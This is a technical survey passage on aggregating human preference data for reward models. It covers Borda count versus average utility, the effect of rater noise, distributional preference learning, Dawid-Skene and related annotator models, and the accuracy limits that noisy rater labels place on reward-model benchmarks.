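*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not always a Bradley-Terry model. In its counterexample, two equally common types of rater judge items A, B and C. One type has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for them, and the other has 1, 2 and 4. Under any Bradley-Terry model, P(A≻B)P(B≻C)P(C≻A) must equal P(B≻A)P(C≻B)P(A≻C), but for this mixture the first product is 0.0478 and the second is 0.0491.

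The pooled fit ranks items by their average chance of beating another item, whatever the raters' tastes. This follows from the proof above, which uses the shared utilities only in its last step. The earlier steps hold for any win shares P(i, j). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for reward models and call the average chance the Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. A penalty on large utilities does not change the ranking, because it only adds another increasing term to f.

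Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's work on tournaments. They also state the theorem for items drawn with unequal probabilities, in which case an opponent that appears more often gets more weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across items and have the same distribution for every item, apart from some unusual distributions. A taste for long answers violates independence because it affects all long answers together.

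Borda count and average utility can rank items differently even when most raters prefer the item with the higher average utility in every pair. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters give A a utility of 10 and the rest give it 0. B gets 3 from 90% of raters and 1 from the rest, and C gets 2 from everyone. If raters always choose the item they value more, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, so B has the highest Borda count, although its average utility is 2.8 and A's is 6.

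### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three equally common types of reader who compare summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another summary | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

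The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, so the pooled fit ranks it first. The fitted gap is only 0.013, and distinguishing a share of 0.503 from an even split by two standard errors would take roughly 100,000 comparisons of one pair.

The margin depends on how noisy the raters are. If everyone's sensitivity is 2 instead of 1, the medium summary wins 58.8% of its comparisons, and if raters never make mistakes, it wins two thirds. At a sensitivity of 0.5, it wins 47.6% and comes last. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so with very noisy raters, averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging gaps. With precise raters, the gaps fall on the flat ends of the curve, so the average depends mostly on how many raters prefer each item.

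A second example by Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of rater. Type A gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. With equal sampling, the pooled fit ranks the first above the second, but doubling the temperature reverses that order.

How often each response is sampled can also reverse the ranking, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. The second response beats the first with a share of 0.502, but against the third response, the first has a share of 0.575 and the second only 0.520. If the first two responses are equally common, the second ranks higher when the third makes up 2% of the sample, but the first ranks higher when the third makes up 4%.

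Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling could matter using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew opinion surveys. They treated political groups as types and estimated each group's utilities from its answers. Changing the sampling of the options could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The study deliberately searched for sampling distributions that change the result, and its model treats disagreement within each political group as noise, so these figures don't estimate how often such changes happen in reward-model data.

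Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which makes sampling harder to control. Adding near-copies of one response gives it more weight as an opponent in comparisons and can change the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that reduces the weight of responses in crowded regions, but the developer must decide when two responses count as similar.

Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers replace several raters' answers with the majority's choice before fitting. With enough raters per pair, the medium summary would then win every comparison with only a 50.3% share.

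The theorem lets each item's utility be set independently, which a real reward model does not. Without this freedom, the learned ranking can be worse than a Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the same few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

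### Noise as voting weight

Because the Borda count averages probabilities, precise raters have more influence than noisy ones. Suppose that two equally large groups have opposite tastes. One prefers A to B by a gap of 1 and has a sensitivity of 3, and the other prefers B to A by a gap of 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.5. The share of answers for A is

(0.9526 + 0.3775)/2 = 0.665

The pooled fit puts A ahead by 0.69, although the average gap is zero. Each precise rater moves the expected share away from one half by 0.453 and each noisy rater by 0.122, so the noisy group would have to be 3.7 times as large as the precise group to produce a tie. Raters who answer completely at random don't change the order, but they pull every share towards one half, which shrinks the fitted gaps.

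A group may lose influence because its members choose less consistently when they are tired or reading in a second language, even if their preferences are just as strong. Giving the more precise group extra weight may be reasonable if it cares more about the choice, but comparisons alone cannot distinguish stronger preferences from less noise. Estimating each rater's sensitivity does not solve the problem, because a model with shared utilities and positive sensitivities would push the noisy group's sensitivity to zero, and the precise group alone would determine the utilities.

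Each rater's influence is also limited, since no rater can move the expected share by more than one half. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of raters slightly prefer one response, by a utility gap of 0.5, and 10% find it offensive and prefer the other by 10.5. The first response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.6 lower.

### Why anonymous answers do not reveal average utility

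A developer who prefers average utility to the Borda count cannot simply compute it from the same data. Suppose that a fifth of raters prefer B to A by a gap of 4 and the rest prefer A to B by a gap of 0.49. With a sensitivity of 1 for everyone, the answers split evenly, and B's average utility is higher by 0.41. Swapping A and B gives a second population whose answers also split evenly, but A's average is higher by the same amount. The developer could not distinguish the two populations even with unlimited answers about this pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity arises with any noise curve that is not a straight line.

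Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters make no mistakes, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous answers. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to every continuous noise curve. In one proof, they take any population, multiply its utilities by M, and add indifferent raters until the original raters make up 1/M of the total, which leaves the average utilities unchanged. If everyone originally preferred A to B by a gap of 1, the share of answers for A falls from 0.731 to 0.550 when M is 10, and to 0.505 when M is 100. As M grows, answers from any starting population approach coin tosses, so no fixed number of answers lets a method beat guessing in every case.

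This is compatible with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that anonymous comparisons generically identify two types' shares and utilities, and therefore the average utilities. The proof assumes exactly two types with logistic noise of a known size, and it uses the exact win shares for all pairs among at least five items. It also excludes exceptional parameter values and sets no limit on the amount of data. The even-split example has only two items, so the proof does not cover it. The dilution argument can apply even to identified mixtures, because the number of answers needed grows without bound as M increases.

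Some information about raters makes average utility easier to learn. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of answers from the same person can be used to estimate how much the gaps vary between raters, and then to correct the pooled fit approximately. With one answer from each type to every comparison, an exact method is available. Suppose there are H equally common types, and keep only the comparisons on which they all agree. The odds of a unanimous vote for i against a unanimous vote for j are the product of the types' separate odds, so

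log-odds = Σ_h (s_hi − s_hj) = H × (average gap)

For the medium and long summaries, the three gaps are −3, 1 and 1. Unanimous votes therefore favour the long summary with probability 0.731, although the medium one wins slightly more individual votes. The drawback is that only 9% of these comparisons are unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues tested this method on chatbot responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Its reward model agreed with the average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the pooled fit. The simulation had the three types answer each pair repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types, no exact method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons can learn from the split votes.

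Response times can help even if every answer comes from a different anonymous rater. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches a boundary for one of the two options. A larger gap makes the evidence drift faster, so strong preferences tend to produce quick answers. They derive a weight for each answer from its response time, so that the weighted answers average to the mean gap. The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, which amounts to equal sensitivity. It also requires response times, which standard preference datasets do not record.

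### Average utility, Borda count or a distribution

Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility because comparisons determine each rater type's utilities only up to an added constant. A ranking that combines utilities across types should not depend on these constants, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only ranking by a weighted average meets this requirement. This excludes, for example, judging each response by its least satisfied type. Equal weight for everyone is then the natural choice, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

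Their argument assumes that utilities are measured in a common unit across rater types. Comparisons do not establish that unit, and a type with larger utilities counts for more in the average.

When raters make no mistakes, the Borda count needs no common unit across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an item's count is then its average percentile across the raters' own rankings, so every rater's scale runs from 0 to 1. The Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly oppose, which may be desirable for a chatbot that serves everyone, though critics object that it rewards bland responses. It can also give raters a reason to lie, since someone who wants A to finish above B can help by claiming to prefer every other item to B.

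Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a pooled model can fail a minority with a strong need, but that a rule that responds to intense preferences could let a small group with extreme views determine the result. In their hypothetical example of the first problem, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A pooled model learns to leave this information out, although a minority needs it badly.

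A third option is to report the distribution of preferences instead of a single ranking. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to state the share of people who would prefer a response. One of its training rewards penalises the squared error of the stated share, which is smallest on average when the judge states the true share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* fits several reward functions whose votes match the observed shares. Both methods keep information that a single score discards, but someone still has to decide which response to give when people disagree. The shares also don't show whether a split comes from conflicting tastes or from noise.

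### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one number. One version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation d for each response. It is trained with Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated noise, using m as the utility and d as the dispersion. The other predicts the probabilities of ten evenly spaced utility values. In both, a wide distribution is meant to show that something missing from the text, such as who the rater was, affects the response's utility.

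They tested DPL on a dataset in which raters had judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. It was clear from the prompts which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models on the labels without indicating which standard each label used. The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, each with a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious versions in the table score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

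| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

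Predicting a distribution reduced harmful choices only when combined with caution, which penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by the other. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both distribution models preferred the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. The single-score model made 47 harmful choices, the cautious ten-value model made 25, and the other cautious model made 38. With so few prompts, the smaller improvement could be chance. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices, not a chatbot trained on them.

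DPL also gives a measure of how much of the variation in utility the text explains:

r² = Var(m)/(Var(m) + average of d²)

For the version of DPL with means and deviations, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined data. The lower value for the combined data shows that DPL can detect a mixture of standards even when the data don't record which standard was used for each comparison. But r² would also fall if raters became less careful, so a low value is not by itself evidence that their tastes conflict.

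*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that the common scale of the means and deviations is arbitrary, but this does not affect r² or the cautious ranking. A more serious limitation is that DPL treats the utilities of two responses as independent. If some raters love two similar responses and others hate both, each response should have a wide distribution, yet the raters may agree almost completely about which is better. The impossibility result also applies to DPL because it learns from the same anonymous comparisons, so its means do not necessarily rank responses by their average utility.

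## How these models differ from categorical annotator models

When raters disagree, distributional preference learning represents the disagreement as a spread of utilities, while categorical annotator models represent it as a mixture of right and wrong answers. Categorical models assume that every item has one unobserved true label and that each rater has a table of error rates. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They developed it for patient records, where the recorded answer may differ from the patient's true one, and researchers now also apply it to preference data.

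### The Dawid-Skene model

Let π_t be the share of items whose true label is t, and let C_k(t, y) be the probability that rater k answers y when the true label is t. The values of C_k form the rater's error table, and each row sums to 1. Given the true label, the model assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If rater k gives item c the label y_kc, the probability of all the answers to that item is

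Σ_t π_t Π_k C_k(t, y_kc)

Dawid and Skene fit the model by EM, treating the true labels as hidden variables. The E-step computes the probability of each possible true label for each item. The M-step sets C_k(t, y) to the share of y among rater k's answers, weighting each answer by the probability that its item's true label is t.

The model can be applied to comparisons by treating each pair as one item with two possible labels, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". A rater's table then has two free values. For example, a rater who chooses the first response 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse has an average accuracy of 75% and a bias towards the first position. Without such a bias, a single accuracy a_k describes the rater.

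Agreement between raters is enough to estimate their accuracies. Raters 1 and 2 give the same answer with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = ½[1 + (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)]

Three raters who judge the same pairs give three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. If the rates are 0.74 for raters 1 and 2, 0.58 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.56 for raters 2 and 3, the corresponding products (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1) are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then (2a₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9, a₂ is 0.8 and a₃ is 0.6. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would give the same agreement rates, so the model needs the same assumption as Crowd-BT, that most raters are not reversed.

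Estimating a separate table for each rater requires many answers per rater. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) tested six categorical models on four language datasets. Models with rater parameters generally did better than those without, but models that estimated each rater in isolation could overfit. A shared prior over raters reduces overfitting by pulling tables based on few answers towards the average.

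### Constant error rates and close pairs

A model with shared utilities also implies that one item in each pair is better, but a pair becomes more ambiguous as the two utilities approach each other, as *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes. The Dawid-Skene model has no such ambiguity, because a rater's accuracy, say 0.75, is the same whether the two responses are almost equal or one of them is nonsense.

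A categorical annotator model can underrate raters who happened to judge close pairs, because it attributes the errors caused by closeness to the raters. Suppose two raters both follow Bradley-Terry with a sensitivity of 1, but one judges only pairs with a utility gap of 0.2 and the other only pairs with a gap of 2.2. The first picks the better item 55% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If votes from other raters have settled the order of every pair, the Dawid-Skene model gives these two raters accuracies of 0.55 and 0.90. It weights each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, here 0.2 and 2.2, so the second rater's vote counts eleven times as much as the first's. A model with utilities would estimate the same sensitivity for both raters.

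Close pairs also violate the independence assumption. Suppose every rater judges equal numbers of close and wide pairs, and so is right 72.5% of the time. Two raters then agree on 50.5% of the close pairs and 82% of the wide ones, or 66.3% overall. Raters with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on only 60.1%. From three raters with these agreement rates, the Dawid-Skene model infers an accuracy of 78.5%. This estimate is too high because the raters tend to be right together on the wide pairs, and the model attributes all of their agreement to skill.

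The models also differ in what one pair implies about another. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.881, even if nobody has compared them. The Dawid-Skene model treats the three pairs as unrelated items, so the first two comparisons are no evidence about the third. It can therefore represent a cycle, where the true labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. If each of these preferences gets 80% of the votes, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes, with the same number of votes for each pair, predicts 50% for every pair.

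### Repeated votes on one pair

Suppose that each rater has a known accuracy of 0.75, and that A and B are equally likely to be better before any votes. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and each vote for B divides them by 3. A vote of 11 to 9 gives odds of 3², or 9 to 1. A vote of 110 to 90 gives A the same 55% share but a margin of 20, so the odds are 3²⁰ to 1.

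Under Bradley-Terry, both votes correspond to a gap of about 0.2, so A's predicted share is 55% however many people vote. The table uses a uniform prior on the Bradley-Terry win probability.

| Votes for A and B | Odds that A is better, Dawid-Skene | Next vote for A | Odds that A is better, Bradley-Terry | Next vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 0.70 | 2 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 110 to 90 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.75 | 12 to 1 | 0.55 |

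With enough votes, the probability that A is better also approaches 1 under Bradley-Terry. The two models still differ in their predictions for the next vote. The Dawid-Skene model gives A a 75% chance of winning it, although A won only 55% of the previous 200. Dawid-Skene makes it nearly certain that A is better because both hypotheses fit the votes badly, but the hypothesis that B is better fits much worse. If A were better, the model would predict about 150 votes for A from 200 raters, with a standard deviation of 6, so the observed 110 is 6.5 standard deviations too low. If B were better, 110 would be almost 10 standard deviations too high.

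Repeated votes on many pairs can therefore test the models. If the same panel judges every pair and has no position bias, the Dawid-Skene model predicts that the better item's share of votes approaches the panel's average accuracy on every pair. Bradley-Terry predicts shares from one half to nearly 1, depending on the gap. With 26 votes, a 13 to 13 split has a probability of 0.4% under Dawid-Skene with an accuracy of 0.75, and 14% under Bradley-Terry with a gap of 0.2. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), a comparison of image generators, collected 26 votes per criterion on each of 27,072 pairs of images, which is enough for this test. Dawid-Skene with a constant accuracy of 0.75 predicts that only about 100 of those pairs would split evenly on each criterion.

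If the data fail the test, that would rule out constant error rates, but it would not show that each rater's judgments vary around shared utilities. Repeated votes in crowdsourcing usually come from different people, who may have stable preferences that conflict with each other.

### Orders that stay fixed and orders that change

Crowd-BT resembles a categorical model in that Chen and colleagues define a rater's reliability η_k as the probability of agreeing with the "true pairwise preference". It differs in that its likelihood sums over the two possible orders separately for each answer, as if a new Bradley-Terry comparison took place each time a rater looked at the pair.

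A model by Gupta and Narayanan (2016), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, keeps the order fixed. Each pair has one true order, which depends on a logistic function of the difference between the items' features. All raters see the same order, and each reverses it with their own probability. Let Δ be the gap, let A be the product over raters of the probabilities of their answers if the first item is better, and let B be the same product if the second is better. The likelihood for the pair is

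σ(Δ)A + σ(−Δ)B

In Crowd-BT, the sum over orders is inside the product over raters, and here it is outside. The next table shows how often two raters agree when each has a reliability of 0.75.

| Gap | Order fixed for each pair | Order redrawn for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.616 |

If the true order of each pair is fixed, raters agree just as often on pairs with close scores as on pairs with distant ones. The gap between the scores affects only how predictable the true order is before anyone answers. If the order is drawn again for each answer, agreement on close pairs falls toward chance, even among perfectly reliable raters.

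With one answer per pair, both models give the same probability, ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ). Most reward-model data therefore cannot be used to distinguish the models, and a reliability fitted to it does not show whether each pair has a true order. Gupta and Narayanan also describe a version without constant error rates, in which the probability of reversing the order varies with the pair.

### Item difficulty

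Adding a difficulty to each item brings the two families closer together. The GLAD model, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), gives rater k an ability α_k and item c a positive easiness β_c. The probability that the rater's label is right is

σ(α_k β_c)

A very easy item has a large β_c, and every rater with positive ability labels it correctly. As β_c approaches zero, all raters get closer to guessing. A rater with negative ability tends to give the wrong label.

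GLAD was designed for single items such as photographs, but applied to comparisons it is almost the same as the model with rater sensitivities. Let d_c equal β_c if the first response in pair c is truly better, and −β_c if the second is. Then

P(k prefers the first response) = σ(α_k d_c)

GLAD uses the formula for a rater with sensitivity α_k, with d_c in place of the utility gap. The only restriction that utilities add is that the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Ten items have 45 pairs, so GLAD estimates 45 values of d_c, while the utility model estimates nine independent gaps. Repeated votes on pairs with no items in common cannot distinguish the two models, so the data must include pairs that share items, such as all three pairs among A, B and C.

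Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of item response theory in which the correct answers are unknown. Psychometricians use item response theory to analyse tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b with probability σ(θ − b). This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each comparison is between a person and a question, and a correct answer counts as a win for the person.

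*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI judges. Each judge competes against pairs of conversations about a shared document, and the generator inserts one flaw into one conversation in each pair. A judge wins only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The strengths of 21 judges ranged from 762 to 1,959 on the Elo scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Gemini-3.1-pro led GPT-5.5 by 92 points, so its odds of a fully correct answer on a given pair were 1.7 times as high.

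This use of Bradley-Terry assigns no utility to either conversation. A pair's strength measures how hard the pair is to judge, which could reflect a small difference in quality or a conspicuous but misleading detail. In the Rasch model, the probability of success on very hard items approaches zero, which is reasonable when a guess has to match the conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. If judges only had to choose between two conversations, guessing would succeed half the time, and the model would need a floor of one half, as in GLAD.

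A wrong entry in the answer key makes a pair look extremely difficult, because good judges keep being marked wrong on it. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs and found that the mislabelled and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the most difficult, so they removed the top 5% by difficulty. Difficulty also depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A model with one ability per judge and one difficulty per pair cannot represent a judge's advantage on conversations it generated.

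*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman et al., 2019) uses a neural network to predict each rater's reliability from the item. One of its simulated raters is always right in a single category and otherwise knows the answer 65% of the time. A single accuracy score would hide this rater's perfect reliability in that category. The model still assumes one true label per item, so it can represent differences in what raters know but not in what they prefer.

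### Facts, taste and single votes

A categorical model suits questions with right answers when several raters judge each pair and items do not recur. For example, if each pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem, and every pair uses a new problem, a utility scale shared across problems adds little. A categorical model also suits comparisons with real cycles, provided that each pair gets enough votes. But error rates can still vary on factual questions. Raters asked which of two countries has more people will make more mistakes when the populations are similar, so a utility model suits this task better.

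On matters of taste, a categorical annotator model infers a correct answer even if none exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes the assumptions behind ordinary preference data: people have a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when they disagree. Some answers may not reflect any preference. If 20 raters choose at random between two responses, and the model has learned from other pairs that each rater is 75% accurate, about half of the time it will give odds of at least 81 to 1 that one response is better. If two groups have opposite tastes, it will treat the larger group as accurate and the smaller one as mistaken.

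With one vote per pair, a categorical annotator model cannot learn the accuracy of raters who have no position bias. If either response is equally likely to be better, the probability of the observed vote is ½a_k + ½(1 − a_k), which is one half whatever the rater's accuracy a_k. The best guess for each pair is then the vote itself. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset of 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, with one crowdworker per pair, so nobody can compute how often raters agreed on a pair.

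Utility models can use data with one vote per pair if the items recur across pairs. *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021) collected the 250,249 judgements of face age that Shejole and colleagues later reused. Each pair has one vote, but each of the 9,150 photographs appears in about 55 pairs. The paper scored rankings with a measure that emphasises the top 100 places and equals 1 for a perfect order. Bradley-Terry scored 0.859 and a random order 0.490. Within ten-year age bands, where the faces are closer in age and each photograph has only about ten comparisons, Bradley-Terry scored between 0.358 and 0.681 on the top ten places and was often worse than a random order.

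Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry combines the two approaches. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) did this with six votes per pair and removed the pairs that tied. The voting step treats the majority's choice as the truth, while Bradley-Terry treats it as one noisy answer. Keeping only the majority's choice discards the vote margins, which carry information about the gaps between items. For a close pair with three votes, the majority's choice contains only three quarters of the information in the separate votes. It also behaves like an answer from a rater with 1.5 times the sensitivity, so the fitted gaps are too large unless every pair has the same number of votes and the modeller allows for the change of scale.

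### Experiments with categorical models

Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD with the Dawid-Skene model and majority voting in a simulation. Fifty raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. On hard images, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. All raters were right on easy images. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but there were probably 25 bad raters for every good one, because majority voting would almost never mislabel an image if 48 of the 50 raters were good.

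Modelling difficulty helps because it changes how much each rater's vote counts. Averaged over all the images, a good rater's accuracy is 0.975 and a bad rater's is 0.77. If each rater is given a single accuracy, a good rater's vote should therefore count three times as much as a bad rater's. On hard images it should count 18 times as much. The simulation was designed to have this contrast, so it shows how large the benefit can be rather than its typical size.

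Whitehill and colleagues also had 20 online workers judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and used two experts' labels as the truth. GLAD labeled 78.1% of the photographs correctly and majority voting 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every photograph "not genuine" would have been correct for 63.8%. They did not report a Dawid-Skene result for these data.

Experiments with AI judges show how overconfident a categorical model can be. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the votes of 38 judges on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which have objectively correct answers, and of 104 judges on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Majority voting used the share of votes as the probability. The last method in the table weights the judges using their accuracy on pairs with known answers.

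| Method | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench log loss | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 0.568 | 90.2% | 0.348 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.9% | 1.682 | 92.7% | 0.470 |
| Weights from known answers | 73.9% | 1.231 | 93.6% | 0.415 |

The Dawid-Skene model chose slightly better answers than majority voting, but its probabilities were much worse. Assigning every JudgeBench pair a probability of one half would give a log loss of 0.693, less than half that of Dawid-Skene. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 6.9, and the model evidently made many such errors. Weighting judges using known answers did not solve the problem, because this still assumes that the judges are independent. Judges from the same family share errors, and when one judge gets a pair wrong, others are likely to as well.

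Li reports that recalibrating the probabilities on labelled pairs reduced the Dawid-Skene log loss on JudgeBench to 0.014. That figure is hard to accept because it would require the right response to have a probability above one half in at least 98% of pairs, and rescaling a score that was right on 71% is very unlikely to achieve this. A more plausible explanation is that nearly all the right answers had the same code in the data, so the calibration could learn the code instead of the judges' quality.

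In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used the Dawid-Skene model to prepare data for preference training. Each pair's true label could be either response or a tie, and they excluded the inferred ties from training. On *MultiPref*, 12% of pairs were ties when all raters counted equally, and 29% were ties according to the model. On *HelpSteer2*, the share rose from 12% to 32%. The tie label lets a categorical model represent close pairs, but it doesn't distinguish degrees of closeness.

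A rater's reliability is the average of their accuracies for the three true labels, and guessing gives one third. Average reliability was 0.646 on *MultiPref* and 0.617 on *HelpSteer2*. Huang and colleagues argue that these scores do not penalise raters who judged more ambiguous pairs, but this holds only as far as the tie label captures the ambiguity, because the model has no other measure of difficulty. The *HelpSteer2* scores do not describe individual people, because the dataset has no rater identities and the researchers used each answer's position in the list instead.

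They then trained two language models with three preference methods on each dataset and evaluated each trained model in three ways. Their procedure, which also gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, improved 32 of the 36 results. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 models for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on *MultiPref*. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

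| Training data | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| All raters equal, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

On Arena-Hard, removing the pairs that raters were least confident about did almost as well as using Dawid-Skene labels. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving out close pairs, which does not require a model of rater errors. On AlpacaEval, the Dawid-Skene labels had a clearer advantage.

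These experiments compare categorical models with one another or with majority voting, and DPO assumes Bradley-Terry once the labels are fixed. A direct comparison with utility models would involve fitting both kinds of model to most of the votes on recurring items and testing their predictions on the rest. If half of the pairs had a utility gap of 0.2 and half a gap of 2.2, predicting votes from only the better item in each pair and the average accuracy would give a log loss of 0.588 per vote, while predicting them from the gaps would give 0.507.

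## How rater noise limits a reward model's measured accuracy

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of its training data, as the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the response labeled as chosen. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, applies this test to pairs in which one answer is verifiably better, so that a good reward model should score that answer higher every time. When the labels are raters' preferences, even a model that scored responses by their true utilities would have an accuracy below 100%, because raters don't always choose the better response.

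### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first response in a pair with probability p. A model that picks the first response matches the label with probability p, and a model that picks the second matches it with probability 1 − p. The highest expected accuracy over a set of pairs is therefore

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If all raters share the same utilities and have sensitivity γ, they prefer the higher-utility item in a pair with utility gap Δ with probability σ(γ|Δ|), and a model with the true utilities reaches the accuracy ceiling. The ceiling falls short of 100% by the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first item in a pair. Statisticians call this shortfall the Bayes error.

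For example, suppose half the pairs in a test have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.2, and each label is one vote from a rater with sensitivity 1. A perfect model matches 88.1% of the labels on the wide pairs and 55.0% on the close ones, or 71.5% overall. With raters of sensitivity 0.5, the same model matches 62.8% overall.

A flawed model that gets every wide pair right and every close pair wrong scores 66.5% with the first raters and 60.3% with the second. Judged by the true order, the two models' accuracies differ by 50 points, but their test scores differ by only 5.0 points with the first raters and 2.5 with the second. Halving the raters' sensitivity halves the difference in scores, so separating the models by two standard errors takes about 3,200 test pairs instead of 800.

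Careless raters have a similar effect. With sensitivity 1 and a reliability of 0.8, the perfect model scores 62.9% and the flawed one 59.9%.

Picking the less popular response lowers the expected accuracy on a pair by |2p − 1|. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls this loss regret and uses it to judge a single reward model against vote shares. The model's accuracy is the ceiling minus its average regret. Rater noise shrinks the regret of a flawed model, but a perfect model has zero regret at any noise level.

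If raters have different tastes, a reward model reaches the accuracy ceiling only by picking the majority's choice on every pair, even when the other response has higher average utility. When the majority's choices form a cycle, no model that gives each response a single score can reach the ceiling.

### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

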